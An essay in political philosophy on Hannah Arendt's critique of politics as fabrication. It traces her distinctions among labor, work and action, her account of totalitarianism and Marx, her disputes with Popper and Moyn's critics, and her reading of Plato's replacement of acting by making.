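# Arendt's critique of politics as fabrication

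## Labor, work and action: Arendt's three human activities

In her critique of politics as fabrication, Hannah Arendt claimed that Western thinkers since Plato have mostly pictured politics as a kind of making, in which someone with a plan shapes a society as a carpenter shapes wood. She thought this picture was mistaken and dangerous. In her view, politics happens when equals begin something together, and none of them controls how it turns out.

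Arendt (1906–1975) was a German-Jewish thinker who studied with the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Karl Jaspers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Hannah Arendt*, she fled Germany in 1933, worked for Jewish refugee organizations in Paris, and reached New York in 1941. *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, her study of the Nazi and Stalinist regimes, made her name in 1951. Seven years later, in *The Human Condition*, Arendt (1958) proposed "nothing more than to think what we are doing". She meant this fairly literally. The book sorts what people do into three activities, labor, work and action, which its central chapters discuss in turn. Margaret Canovan's introduction to the book quotes a research proposal from about 1959 in which Arendt described it as "a kind of prolegomena" to a systematic political theory, which she never completed. The preliminary task was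 to distinguish action from labor and work, with which people usually confuse it.

The book does not offer a political program. *Hannah Arendt (1906-1975)* (2025), an entry in Springer's *Encyclopedia of Phenomenology*, attributes this to Arendt's view that how to act is a practical question that people settle when they start to act together, and that the philosopher is the person least able to settle it for them from outside.

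### What each activity leaves behind

Labor is the repeated effort of keeping life going. Baking bread is labor because the household eats the loaf within a day or so, and somebody has to bake another. Arendt also counted daily cleaning as labor, because the dirt comes back. She remarked that only the mythical stables Hercules cleaned stay clean once the job is over. Labor has no beginning or end of its own and stops only when the laborer dies.

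Work, which Arendt also called making or fabrication, produces durable things from material. Building a table is work because the table may outlive the carpenter and several generations of owners. Tables, houses and city walls form what Arendt called the world, the man-made setting that exists before any one person is born and remains after that person dies.

Action is beginning something new among other people, through deeds and speech. A tenant who knocks on the neighbors' doors and proposes that they face the landlord together is acting. Even if the tenant carries a clipboard, the exchange takes place directly between people, not through a product.

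Arendt admitted that her distinction between labor and work was unusual and that earlier theorists offered almost nothing to support it. Her main evidence was linguistic. Greek, Latin, French, German and English each have two etymologically unrelated words for these activities (*laborare* and *facere* in Latin, for instance) and have kept both even though speakers use them interchangeably. She added that the noun "labor" never names a finished product, while "work" does, as in "a work of art".

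Farming is the hardest case for Arendt's distinction between labor and work. Tilling is a clear example of labor, yet over many years it turns wilderness into cultivated land, which looks like a durable product. Arendt replied that a field goes wild again unless somebody keeps tilling it, whereas a table needs only ordinary care. Her reply is reasonable but not decisive, since she also conceded that an abandoned chair eventually rots back into the soil. The problem matters less for her critique of politics, which depends mostly on the distinction between work and action.

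### Poiesis and praxis

Arendt's distinction between work and action draws on Aristotle, who carefully separated *poiesis* (making) from *praxis* (acting) in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. She also took from him the notion of *energeia*, or actuality, which covers activities that pursue no end beyond themselves and leave no work behind. Flute-playing is a stock example, because the performance is itself the work and no object remains when it ends. Arendt put political speech and deeds in the same class.

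Arendt borrowed selectively from Aristotle. He found the highest case of actuality in contemplation and ranked politics below it, which she dismissed in a footnote as "of no importance in our context". She also noticed that he blurred his own distinction between acting and making. He observed that benefactors love the people they have helped more than those people love them, and explained this by saying that the benefactor has "made" something of the recipient's life and loves it as a poet loves a poem. For Arendt, this explanation spoils the relationship that the good deed should have established between two people, because it turns one of them into the other's product.

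According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arendt learned from Heidegger to read the philosophical tradition against itself, looking beneath worn concepts for the experiences that first gave rise to them. Her arguments from old pairs of words fit that description. But an old word can preserve a prejudice as easily as an insight, so her distinctions are justified only if they describe the activities well.

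### Seven features of fabrication

Arendt describes seven features of fabrication across her chapters on work and action, though she never numbers them. A carpenter building a table illustrates all seven.

1. A model fixed beforehand. The carpenter has a mental picture or a drawing before touching the wood, and judges the finished table by it. The model survives the job, so the same drawing can serve for a hundred more tables.
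2. Material to work upon. Planks do not grow as planks. Somebody has felled a tree to get them, and Arendt saw an element of violence in this.
3. A maker who can work alone. The carpenter may take on an apprentice, but needs nobody's agreement to get from the drawing to the table. Arendt went further and held that mastery of a craft requires isolation.
4. Means chosen for an end. The design settles which tools the job needs, how many helpers and in what order. While the job lasts, the only question about anything in the workshop is whether it helps to produce the table.
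5. A definite and predictable finish. The carpenter knows in advance what "done" looks like. Arendt thought this feature sufficient by itself to tell fabrication from every other human activity.
6. A durable product. The table stays in the world after the work on it has stopped.
7. The maker's freedom to destroy it. If the table wobbles, the carpenter can break it up and start again, because nobody's life hangs on one table.

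Someone who works under these conditions controls the process from start to finish. Arendt called this person *homo faber*, Latin for man the maker, and described the maker as master "of himself and his doings". Only the maker has this control, since bodily need drives the laborer and the person who acts depends on other people.

The carpenter is idealized. Arendt knew that many factory workers have no idea what the finished product will look like, but she set such cases aside as important for history and irrelevant to a description of the activity itself. So the seven features describe fabrication in its pure form, and an actual job can have more or less of them.

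### Plurality, natality and the web of relationships

Action starts instead from what Arendt called plurality, the fact that "men, not Man, live on the earth and inhabit the world". Plurality means that people are both equal and distinct. If they were not equal, they could not understand one another or plan for those who come after them. If they were not distinct, they would not need speech, since a few signs for hunger and thirst would do. A craftsman can make many tables from one drawing, but people are not repetitions of a single model. If they were, Arendt wrote, action would be an unnecessary luxury, an interference with general laws of behavior.

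Natality is the capacity, which each person has by being born, to begin something new. Arendt says that speaking and acting among others is "like a second birth", because a person who does so takes on the fact of having been born and does something with it. The idea has roots in her early work on Augustine, the late Roman theologian, whom she quotes as writing that God created man so that there might be a beginning. According to a Perlego guide to her key concepts, her dissertation on Augustine, published in 1929, contains her first significant break with Heidegger, whose philosophy centered on human mortality. In Canovan's reading, Arendt answers him by basing hope for human affairs on the steady arrival of new people, any of whom may interrupt what earlier people began.

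Arendt concluded from natality that we can expect the unexpected from human beings, because each of them is unique. This inference is weak on its own, because unique things can still behave predictably. Perhaps no two snowflakes are alike, but they all melt at the same temperature. What she called the web of relationships supports her conclusion better. Every deed affects people who already have ties, quarrels and plans of their own. They respond with new deeds, to which others respond in turn, so that "every reaction becomes a chain reaction". Action therefore almost never achieves exactly what the person who began it intended, and nobody is the author of the resulting story, not even the person who started it and lives through it.

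For Arendt, this unpredictability involves more than a shortage of information, because the meaning of a deed depends on a story that the deed has only just begun. If the only difficulty were working out a deed's logical consequences, she observed, an electronic computer could foretell the future. A carpenter has a model to guide the job from the beginning, whereas the meaning of an action becomes clear at the end, and mostly to the historian. Forecasting what people will do may still be possible, since much human behavior is regular, as Arendt knew. But her account suggests that even a good forecast would leave out part of what the people involved are trying to understand.

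Action is also irreversible. People can destroy anything they have made, but according to Arendt they can never undo, or even reliably control, the processes they start by acting. The only remedies she saw were forgiving and promising, which are themselves things people do with one another.

### A table and a tenants' union

Suppose a tenant, tired of a broken boiler, decides that the building needs a tenants' union, and a carpenter in the same building decides that evening to build a table. By the weekend, the carpenter has a table that matches the drawing, while the tenant has got only as far as a meeting.

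The tenant may well have come with a plan, such as a rent strike, but one neighbor wants only the boiler fixed and another wants the tenants to buy the building. What the union becomes depends on what they say to each other, so the plan cannot determine its form as the drawing determined the table's. The neighbors also differ from the carpenter's oak, which may split but cannot propose changes to the plan. And while the carpenter could have worked alone, a union needs more than one member. Arendt wrote that to be isolated "is to be deprived of the capacity to act".

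The choice of means for an end is the hardest feature of fabrication to contrast with action, because the tenants clearly have an end, which is to get heat. Arendt did not deny this. She wrote that most action and speech concerns some worldly interest that lies between people and gives them something to talk about. But she claimed that people also reveal who they are and form relationships as they act. A neighbor everyone took for timid might turn out to be the one who stands up to the landlord, and people who had only nodded on the stairs might begin to rely on each other. These relationships may help to repair the boiler, but they are not tools for repairing it. Arendt even located the greatness of a deed in the performance itself, apart from both its motive and its achievement. Tenants who lose their case and spend the winter without heat could fairly object that the achievement mattered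 a great deal.

If the tenants win and the boiler is fixed, the union is still not finished in the way the table was when its last joint dried. The landlord may sell the building, tenants in the next street may copy the idea, or a member may run for city council. Someone could correctly predict one of these things, but nobody at the first meeting could have said where it would all end, because what they started has no built-in point at which it is complete.

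The union's minutes, banners and signed agreement are durable, but they are products of work. Its power, meaning what the members can do because they act together, "vanishes the moment they disperse", as Arendt wrote of power generally. Yet the consequences of that first knock on the door may outlast the table. Arendt held both that deeds are more fleeting than bread unless somebody remembers and records them, and that the processes they start can continue without limit. These views are compatible because a deed can be over and forgotten while its effects continue. The founder therefore can't undo those effects the way one can break up a bad table. The founder can resign, or persuade the others to dissolve the union, but the landlord still knows who signed the letter, and the neighbors who fell out over the rent strike still live in the same building.

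It is less clear whether Arendt would have called any of this politics. In the labor movement, she distinguished trade unions, which defended the economic interests of one class, from the workers' political movement, which at rare moments proposed a new form of government, as with the system of people's councils that reappeared in the Hungarian revolution of 1956. A tenants' union that bargains over rent and heating looks more like a trade union. But she also insisted that people reveal who they are even when wholly intent on some material object, and that the smallest act in the most limited circumstances can have boundless consequences. Founding the union is action either way. Its standing as politics, in her demanding sense, would depend on whether the tenants want a share in running the building or only a better deal from whoever runs it.

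## Totalitarianism and the belief that history can be made, 1951 to 1958

Arendt arrived at the difference between making and acting by studying the Nazi and Stalinist regimes, several years before she explained it with examples such as tables and flute players. In the first two parts of *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), as Kohn explains in *Totalitarianism*, she looked for elements in modern antisemitism and European imperialism that later came together in totalitarian movements. The third part examines the regimes in power. Arendt called their concentration camps laboratories in which the regimes tested their belief that everything is possible. The people who ran the camps stripped prisoners of legal standing, then put them in situations where no decent choice remained, and finally broke down whatever made one person respond differently from another. She thought the aim was to fabricate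 a new kind of human being whose reactions would never vary.

### Executing the laws of nature and history

Arendt developed this idea into a theory in *Ideology and Terror* (1953), an essay that later became the last chapter of the book. She asked whether totalitarian government was just tyranny with modern means. Political thinkers had long defined tyranny as lawless rule by one man in his own interest. Hitler and Stalin broke many laws, including their own, yet both claimed to obey a higher law more strictly than any government before them.

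Arendt thought the word "law" had changed its meaning under totalitarianism. An ordinary statute forbids certain acts and stays fixed while people move and act around it. The Nazi law of nature and the Bolshevik law of history were laws of motion, describing where the human species was supposedly heading as "inferior" races or "dying" classes disappeared. The regime was meant to speed this up by carrying out at once the death sentences that Nature or History had supposedly already passed. Guilt and innocence then made no difference, because the victims had done nothing against the system and the killers believed they were only executing a higher court's verdict.

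Arendt compared constitutional laws to fences that separate people but leave channels between them, so that each newcomer has room to start something without wrecking what already exists. A tyrant removes the fences and leaves a desert, in which frightened people can still move a little. Total terror puts a "band of iron" around them and presses them together, as though their plurality had vanished into "One Man of gigantic dimensions". Even the regime's supporters lost their standing as distinct people. She gave the example of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who picked recruits from photographs by racial criteria, so that a candidate's convictions hardly mattered.

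Arendt wrote that the ultimate goal of totalitarian terror was "the fabrication of mankind", for which the regime sacrificed individuals to the species. Birth became a nuisance to the regime because every new person might interrupt the process.

Terror was not sufficient without ideology, which Arendt defined as the logic of a single idea. An ideologist deduces everything from one premise and does not let later experience change the conclusions. Arendt illustrated this with the argument that interrogators used on loyal Communists during the Soviet purges. The interrogator reminded the accused that they both believed history was a class struggle and that the Party led it, so the Party was always right. He then said that history now required the Party to punish certain crimes, so it needed criminals. Either the accused had committed these crimes or the Party was calling on him to play the criminal.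 If he refused to confess, he would contradict everything he had lived for.

The argument is chilling because a believer could follow every step. But its explanation of how the regimes worked relies heavily on what their leaders said about themselves, and many officials may have acted simply out of fear or ambition. Arendt partly conceded this when she described the ideal subject of totalitarian rule as someone who can no longer tell fact from fiction, rather than as a convinced Nazi or Communist.

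### The unfinished book on Marx

*The Origins of Totalitarianism* covered the origins of Nazism much more fully than those of Bolshevism. The historian Gershom Scholem complained that it left out socialism, and in July 1951 Arendt agreed with him. She then applied to the Guggenheim Foundation for money to study "Totalitarian Elements in Marxism". Ludz (2023), in *Hannah Arendt's Trains of Thought 1951 to 1955*, reconstructs the project from letters and manuscripts. Arendt planned one part on Marx, another on Marxism and socialism from 1870 to 1917, and a third on the development from Lenin to Stalin. She expected to finish within two years.

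The foundation gave her a fellowship in April 1952. In January 1953 she told it that her original statement of the project was inadequate, and in April it refused to renew the grant. She could not keep the study to Marx. In November she wrote to her friend Kurt Blumenfeld that anyone who touches Marx cannot do anything "without looking at the entire tradition of political philosophy".

Arendt had already suspected this in March 1951, when she told Jaspers, in a letter whose main thought she called half-baked, that philosophy was not altogether innocent of what had happened. She meant that Western philosophers had never had a clear concept of politics, because they spoke about man in the singular and dealt with plurality only in passing. She did not mean that Hitler had anything to do with Plato. Her accusation against philosophy is much broader than the one in the Guggenheim application.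 If it is right, Marx inherited the mistake, and so did many thinkers who had no sympathy for him.

Arendt gave six lectures on Marx and the tradition at Princeton in the autumn of 1953. A surviving manuscript, which Ludz thinks may contain the end of the series, describes what would happen if Marx's "socialized mankind" ever came about. People would function according to their nature instead of acting, and newborns would be "only the most recent specimens of an old species". The passage resembles her account of the camps, although the condition it describes does not require cruelty.

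This is a severe reading of Marx. The *Communist Manifesto*, which he wrote with Engels, describes communism as an association in which the free development of each is the condition for the free development of all. Arendt complained to Jaspers in May 1953 that Marx cared for neither freedom nor justice and was "a terrible pain in the neck". She never completed the book, but she used parts of the research in her essays of the next few years and in *The Human Condition*.

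### From knowing history to making it

*The Modern Concept of History* (Arendt, 1958) traces the idea that people make history to a crisis of confidence in the seventeenth century. The telescope had shown that the senses mislead us even about whether the sun moves. If people could not trust what was given to them, perhaps they could at least know what they had made themselves.

The Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico (1668–1744) applied this thought to history. He argued that we can prove theorems in geometry because we make geometry ourselves, whereas to prove anything about nature we would have to make nature. In his view, only God, who made nature, fully knows it, but human beings can know history because they made it.

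Arendt pointed out that this argument made processes more interesting than the things or events they lead to, because knowing a thing now meant knowing how it came into being. Herodotus, the first Greek historian, wanted to save particular great deeds from being forgotten, whereas modern historians increasingly looked for one long development in which each deed was a stage.

Vico's argument depends on the word "make", which is ambiguous between what Arendt distinguishes as making and acting. A geometer who constructs a triangle decides what goes into it. The Parisians who stormed the Bastille in 1789 helped to bring about the French Revolution, but none of them had designed it, and they could not tell from taking part what it would become. If people "make" history only by acting, they don't acquire a maker's knowledge of it.

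Vico's mistake did little political harm, in Arendt's view, because he only wanted to understand the past. When she enlarged the essay for *Between Past and Future* (1961), she explained how Marx went further. Vico and the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel both believed that a historian looking back could see higher aims behind the narrow purposes of the people involved, but it never occurred to either of them to use those aims as a plan. Marx made them a plan for revolutionaries to carry out, as a carpenter works from a drawing.

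The first of Arendt's two objections was that Marx confused a meaning with an end. A carpenter hammers in order to join two boards, but became a carpenter for the sake of something that no finished table can supply. Hegel had taken freedom to be the meaning of history as a whole. Marx turned it into an end product, and Arendt replied that freedom can never be a product in the way a table is. For example, the members of a group that governs itself are free while they deliberate and decide, and nobody could give them this freedom afterwards as the result of a process in which they had no say.

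Her second objection was that the belief in "making history" deprives the lives of earlier generations of meaning. If history is an object under construction, it must be finished at some point, and Arendt thought Marx was the only believer in "making history" who saw this. But once the classless society exists, all earlier struggles and sufferings have no more meaning than a hammer and nails do once the table is finished. Immanuel Kant had already found it bewildering that earlier generations should toil only so that the last one could live in the completed building.

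Arendt thought the error reached well beyond Marxism. She found it in any talk of fighting a war to end all wars or making the world safe for democracy, slogans associated with Woodrow Wilson. That seems too sweeping, because people can work for a more lasting peace without imagining that they have the blueprint for it or that it will end history.

### Is total terror fabrication at all?

The idea that a made thing must be finished complicates Arendt's own account. Her phrase "the fabrication of mankind" suggests that totalitarian rule was the most extreme form of politics as making. Yet she also insisted that the terror had neither a goal nor a stopping point.

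Totalitarian terror did not serve a purpose in the way a tool does. Police in an ordinary dictatorship terrorize opponents until the opposition gives up. According to Arendt, terror becomes total only when it no longer depends on opposition and continues after none is left. She had pointed out in 1951 that the Nazis, in the middle of a war and short of trains and building material, built costly extermination camps and transported millions of people to them. Undermining their own war effort in this way does not fit the model of a craftsman choosing means for an end.

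Totalitarian terror also could never be finished, whereas Arendt considered a definite end the surest mark of fabrication. She argued that the killing would continue even if a totalitarian movement conquered the whole world. If the law of nature is to eliminate the unfit, the rulers must keep finding new categories of unfit people, or the law itself comes to a stop.

Totalitarian rule lacked other features of fabrication too. The rulers claimed only to execute a law, not to direct the work as craftsmen do. They left no durable product, and Arendt compared their rule to a sandstorm that might ravage the earth but could not establish a permanent world. Totalitarian rule even destroyed fabrication in the everyday sense. A cabinetmaker who keeps out of politics can go on making cabinets under an ordinary tyrant, but total domination invades private life, including the workshop.

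Totalitarian rule resembles fabrication in an important but limited way. The Nazis and Bolsheviks had a picture of the humanity they wanted, treated living people as the material for it, and felt free to destroy whatever did not fit. One way to reconcile Arendt's statements is that the regimes justified using people up by promising a finished product, but then operated without any point at which it would be finished. In Marx's picture of history, by contrast, the work would end. Arendt did not offer this reconciliation herself, and her terms kept shifting. In *Between Past and Future* she described totalitarian rule as a kind of action, in which people act so consistently on a hypothesis that it becomes true. A regime announces that a class is dying out, kills its members, and can then cite their deaths as proof. This is a shrewd description of how such regimes treated truth, but it is odd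 to call it action, because she believed that action depends on plurality and that total terror destroys plurality.

Fabrication helps to explain why leaders thought they were entitled to treat people as raw material, but Arendt also needed the law of movement and the logic of ideology to explain why the killing in the camps had no stopping point. Auschwitz and the Soviet purges therefore do not prove that all politics modeled on making leads to mass killing.

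### "It cannot be fabricated"

Arendt also found people outside totalitarian regimes who believed that they could make history, including some of the fiercest American opponents of communism. Her essay "The Ex-Communists" appeared in the Catholic magazine *Commonweal* on March 20, 1953, two weeks after Stalin's death and at the height of Senator Joseph McCarthy's campaign against suspected Communists. The essay was partly a review of *Witness*, the memoir of Whittaker Chambers, who had spied for the Soviet Union in the 1930s and later informed on others who had done the same.

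A later article in *Commonweal* explains the essay's central distinction between former Communists and ex-Communists. Former Communists had left the party and moved on to other things. Ex-Communists such as Chambers had changed sides but still saw history as a final battle between two camps, and still thought the battle justified informing on people. Arendt summarized their reasoning as the old story that one cannot fight a dragon without becoming one. She called them "makers of history" and said a free society had to defend itself against them.

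Near the end, Arendt stated her objection in the terms she later used to organize *The Human Condition*. She wrote that American democracy is a living thing and not "the image of a thing which I can make; it cannot be fabricated". Dissent belongs to it as much as consent does, and only the Constitution and the Bill of Rights may limit dissent. She argued that anyone who tries to "make America more American" according to a preconceived idea destroys it and will end up using police methods.

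The connection with the police is fairly direct. A carpenter with a plan can recognize a board that does not fit. Officials with a plan for the true American can likewise regard a dissenting citizen as a defect, and informers help them find the defects. Arendt took some risk in publishing this, because she had been a citizen for only two years and the government was threatening to strip naturalized Americans of their citizenship.

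She made a related point in "Understanding and Politics", published in *Partisan Review* that summer (1953). She observed that well-meaning people wanted to use books as weapons against totalitarianism. But she argued that words used as weapons stop being speech and become clichés, and that the result is indoctrination, which brings violence into politics whatever cause it serves. She added that a free country would be worse at indoctrination than totalitarian propagandists anyway.

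The model in these essays is democratic, so Arendt's objection to politics as fabrication did not depend on the model being bad.

### Popper's piecemeal engineer

The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper had attacked some of the same beliefs in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He rejected what he called historicism, the doctrine that history follows laws that let us predict its course. He also rejected utopian social engineering, the attempt to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. He recommended piecemeal social engineering instead, in which reformers tackle one urgent evil at a time. A government might introduce unemployment insurance, for example, watch for unintended effects, and correct them. Popper objected to utopian engineering largely because it makes mistakes hard to learn from. When everything changes at once, nobody can tell which change did the damage, and planners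 who are fully committed to the blueprint are tempted to silence their critics.

Arendt's objection goes further because it applies to projects of any size. Suppose the officials who design the insurance scheme regard the unemployed only as people whose behavior it must steer. They then treat the unemployed as a maker treats material, even if the scheme is modest and works well. Arendt wrote in 1958 that the hope for "an engineering science of human relations" sounded frightening, and she traced it to social scientists who had decided to treat man as an entirely natural being. *Politics between philosophy and polemics* (Cornelissen, 2014) finds a similar gap between her and Popper. It argues that although Popper wanted to stop asking who should rule, he still assumed that politics is ultimately about some people governing others.

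Some of Arendt's objections to engineering do not apply to Popper. She wrote that no "engineering management of human affairs" could eliminate unpredictability, but he expected surprises and recommended small steps because of them. He could also answer that piecemeal reform leaves citizens free to criticize the reformers and vote them out. Somebody also has to work out the contribution rates, since a badly designed scheme leaves people without money for food.

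Popper and Arendt still disagree about the role of citizens. In Popper's scheme, citizens can report that a policy is hurting them, and a good government will listen. Arendt wanted them to be involved earlier, in deciding together what the problem is and what to do about it. Piecemeal engineering allows this but doesn't require it.

### Moyn's criticism

Samuel Moyn, who teaches law and history at Yale, thinks that intellectuals of Arendt's generation learned the wrong lesson from totalitarianism. His book *Liberalism against Itself* (2023) opens with "Cold War liberalism was a catastrophe—for liberalism", which Frame (2024) takes in a review as a summary of its argument. Moyn argues that liberals once believed in emancipation and progress, but that the Cold War liberals, frightened by communism, gave up that hope. Soziopolis' *the haunted house of liberalism* quotes a passage in which he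 says they removed Rousseau, Hegel and Marx from the liberal tradition as threats to individual freedom.

Moyn devotes a chapter to each of six thinkers, including Arendt. La Vie des idées' *The Liberals Cold War* lists the error that each represents in his account, and Arendt's is sympathy with empire. In The Nation's interview *Is Liberalism a Politics of Fear?*, Moyn accused Cold War liberals of assuming that global and non-white emancipation was a lost cause. This bears on the critique of fabrication because readers who come to associate "making history" with terror may turn against any organized attempt to change society for the better.

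Many of the replies dispute the label. Hiruta (2019), in *Hannah Arendt, Liberalism, and Freedom from Politics*, notes that Arendt presented her defense of political freedom as a challenge to liberals because she thought they understood freedom as freedom from politics. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Taking Liberties* reports that Moyn himself concedes much of this, admitting that her thought has different foundations from that of the others and placing her near a "strange" kind of Cold War liberalism. Seyla Benhabib, a political philosopher who answered Moyn in a forum with Gibson and Banaszewski, objected that he implicates Arendt by association.

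Other critics doubt Moyn's history. In *The Anti-Liberal* (Liberties), the historian David Bell points out that Moyn has elsewhere written that liberals lost their way a century before the Cold War, in which case Arendt and her contemporaries can hardly have ruined a healthy tradition. In *the book of liberal maladies* (Unpopular Front), John Ganz observes that Moyn's story of an intellectual original sin closely resembles the stories Cold War liberals told about utopian thinkers.

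Arendt's ideas could discourage emancipation whether or not she was a liberal, and the evidence in her texts is mixed. She spent a third of *The Origins of Totalitarianism* on the damage done by European imperialism, and in "The Ex-Communists" she defended dissenters against people who claimed to have history on their side. Her argument also allows a colonized people to demand independence, because they can begin that struggle without claiming to know how history ends. But she listed "establishing a new society in which justice will be guaranteed forever" among the grandiose aims she distrusted, and she said little there about how to tell such an aim from an ordinary demand for justice. If Moyn is right that she dismissed non-white emancipation, she also failed to recognize action in some of the places where people were beginning something new in her lifetime.

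## How Plato replaced acting with making

Arendt's research on Marx led her back to the start of Western political philosophy, and she came to think that philosophers began treating politics as making there. She made this argument in "The Traditional Substitution of Making for Acting", a section of *The Human Condition*, and gave much of the detail in "What Is Authority?", an essay in *Between Past and Future*. She argued that Plato found action so unreliable that he replaced it with making, which a single competent person could control. Later philosophers adopted the substitution and mostly forgot that making had replaced action.

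Arendt first explained why anyone would want a substitute for action. Action is unpredictable and irreversible, and has no single author, because many people take part in it. A tenant organizer, for example, would avoid these problems if she did not need her neighbors' agreement.

Arendt was struck by how monotonous the proposed remedies for the frustrations of action have been throughout history. Nearly all of them recommend an activity, most obviously fabrication, in which one person, isolated from everyone else, remains "master of his doings from beginning to end". But these frustrations come from plurality, so removing them completely would mean removing plurality too, and the public realm with it. She therefore thought that a consistent argument against democracy becomes an argument against all politics. This holds only for complete remedies, since people can also reduce uncertainty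 by making promises to each other, which preserves plurality.

### The mild tyrant

The simplest remedy is to let one person decide. Arendt included many governments in this category, from outright tyranny to benevolent despotism, and even democracies in which the people act as one collective body. She objected that these governments "work too well", not that they are cruel, since often they are not.

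Her example was Peisistratus, who ruled Athens as a tyrant in the sixth century BCE. Aristotle reported that he was "kindly and mild in everything" and that people compared his reign with the mythical Golden Age. Peisistratus encouraged the Athenians to mind their private business and leave public affairs to him. Arendt added that Periander, the tyrant of Corinth, made antiquity's only attempt to abolish slavery, which failed.

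Under such a ruler, citizens gain stability, security and a better living, but lose the time and opportunity to deal with public business. Arendt warned that these advantages lead to "an inevitable loss of power", even if the disaster comes much later. Power in her sense depends on people acting together, so she was predicting that citizens who never handle public business will lose the ability to do so.

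The history of Athens does not support her view very well. Peisistratus died around 527 BCE, and within twenty years the Athenians, with Spartan help, had driven out his son Hippias and adopted the reforms of Cleisthenes that led to democracy. Decades of private life had evidently not made them unfit for politics. A Corinthian slave, who had no place in the public realm to lose, could also reasonably have preferred Periander to an assembly of free slave owners. Her example does support the narrower claim that a ruler can improve everything citizens receive from government and still deprive them of a share in governing, a loss that no further improvement in what they receive will make up for.

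### Separating those who know from those who do

Plato wanted something more durable than a good tyrant. Arendt found the shortest version of his solution in the *Statesman*, a late dialogue in which a visitor from Elea, usually called the Stranger, tries to define the true political expert.

Greek had two verbs for acting, *archein* (to begin or to lead) and *prattein* (to carry something through). According to Arendt, the Greeks had understood these as two parts of one activity, in which one person begins an enterprise and others join and complete it. The beginner depends on these others, who come of their own accord and with their own aims. Plato saw this dependence as the weak point and wanted the beginner to stay in complete control of what he had begun, so he separated the two parts and gave them to different people. The Stranger explains that the true ruler does not act himself but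 rules those who can act.

The change was easy to overlook because *archein* also meant "to rule". The person who began things became the person who gave orders, and the companions became subordinates. If the tenants' union were run this way, the organizer would decide when to start a rent strike and issue instructions, without having to convince anyone that it was a good idea. The neighbors would still collect signatures and withhold rent, but they would no longer decide anything. Arendt wrote that Plato was the first to divide people into those who know what to do without doing it and those who do it without knowing.

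Arendt called rule the hallmark of every attempt to escape from politics. By rule she meant the notion that people can live together lawfully only when some are entitled to command and the rest have to obey. The usual classification of governments rests on this notion, since it distinguishes them only by whether one person rules (monarchy), a few (oligarchy) or many (democracy). Arendt thought the notion came from distrust of action rather than from contempt for people or a desire for power.

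In the Greek household, knowing and doing were already separate. The master knew what the house needed, and the slaves carried out his orders without having to understand them. Early in the *Statesman*, the Stranger asserts that there is no difference between a large household and a small city as far as government is concerned. Arendt thought this was revolutionary, because the Greeks believed that command belonged in the household, while citizens in the polis, the city-state, spoke to one another as equals. In the *Republic*, Plato proposes that the city's guardians hold their wives, children and property in common. Arendt argued that he wanted to extend the family until one household included every citizen, although readers often conclude that he wanted to abolish the family.

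Plato's arrangement promised a more lasting order than tyranny. A tyrant shuts everyone else out of public life and has to worry about their plots. Plato gave each citizen some part in public affairs, but the parts fitted together so closely that the citizens would behave like one man and could not even disagree. He also applied the pattern within each person, where reason was to command the passions as the philosopher commands the city.

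### Models and yardsticks

A free Athenian had little reason to accept the position of a slave, so Plato needed a better justification for obedience. Arendt explains in "What Is Authority?" that Greek public life offered him none, because the tyrant ruled by force and the general's right to command lapsed with the emergency. Plato turned to private life and the skilled trades, and compared the ruler with a shepherd, a helmsman, a physician and a master of slaves. He liked these relationships because one side is bound to obey before anyone gives an order, as patients come under a physician's authority by falling ill.

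Arendt thought Plato had a personal motive. After an Athenian jury condemned his teacher Socrates to death in 399 BCE, Plato concluded that persuasion was too weak to guide a city or keep a philosopher safe in it. He did not want to use violence either. Truth seemed to offer an alternative, because people who see that something is self-evident cannot help accepting it. But only a few people can be compelled this way, and a city consists of the many. For them Plato ended the *Republic* with a story about rewards and punishments after death, which Arendt was sure he did not believe.

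Plato called these truths ideas. An idea, or *eidos*, is the single form that many particular things share, as all beds share the idea of a bed. The Greek word meant the shape or look of a thing, and Arendt believed Plato had borrowed it from craftsmen, who picture the product's shape before they start making it.

Arendt also believed that Plato's ideas originally had nothing to do with politics. In the *Symposium* the highest idea is beauty, and the philosopher wants only to contemplate it. In the *Republic* the highest idea is the good. Arendt pointed out that "good" in Greek always implied "good for" something, so an idea of this kind is fit for use. She located the change in Plato's parable of the cave. A prisoner who has seen nothing but shadows escapes and discovers the world above. When he goes back down, he can't see in the dark, can't explain what he has found, and has reason to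 fear for his life. In her reading, he starts treating the ideas as standards for other people's behavior only when he is in this predicament.

The comparison with craftsmen made this new use seem natural. A carpenter looks to the idea of a bed to build one, and a customer can look to the same idea to judge the bed. A philosopher could likewise use the idea of justice to construct a city or to judge what its citizens do. Arendt remarked that there is "no great difference" between using the ideas as models and using them, a little more crudely, as yardsticks. A yardstick lies outside the things it measures and does not change with them. Plato's standards lie outside the citizens in the same way, and debate among the citizens does not alter what justice is. The young Aristotle, still under Plato's influence, compared the most perfect law with a builder's plumb line, rule and compass.

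A yardstick differs from a model in that people can use it to find that something falls short without taking charge of rebuilding it. A court, for example, may strike down a law as unequal and leave an elected assembly to write another. But if the judges claim that their standard comes from a source no citizen can question, Arendt's comparison still applies to them. It applies much less to a standard that the citizens adopted after argument and are free to change, because that standard came out of their acting together.

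### How the expert entered politics

The craftsman was more useful to Plato as a model for the ruler than the shepherd, because a craftsman needs only ordinary mastery of a trade. A shepherd belongs to a higher species than his sheep, and the Stranger admits that anyone that far above human beings would have to be a god.

This also made rule look impersonal. When a builder warns that a wall will collapse, a sensible client defers to the builder's knowledge of walls, not to the builder personally. Arendt writes that the compelling factor lies "in the impersonal object of his art or craft". The philosopher-king can likewise claim to consult the ideas and pass on what they require, so citizens who obey him seem to be yielding to the truth and not to another man's will.

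According to Arendt, it is in Plato that the expert "enters the realm of political action for the first time". Plato's statesman is competent to deal with human affairs just as a carpenter is competent to make furniture. Someone who objects to his decision is therefore merely a layman who has misunderstood, whereas among equals an objection to going to war is an opinion that the others must answer. With the comparison to carpenters, Plato also introduced into political thought the violence that makers do to their material, which Arendt thought was glaringly evident in the *Republic*.

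In the *Laws*, generally considered Plato's last work, the ideas have become laws, and even the expert has little left to decide. Arendt outlined this development in a footnote. In the *Republic*, the ruler differs from the ruled as an expert differs from a layman. In the *Statesman*, the difference is between one who knows and one who does, and by the *Laws*, people need only apply unchangeable rules. She was struck by how few human abilities politics required by the end. Citizens of such a state could have the illusion of freedom, since they did not depend on other men. But Plato called the law the "despot" of the rulers, using the Greek word for the master of a household with slaves.

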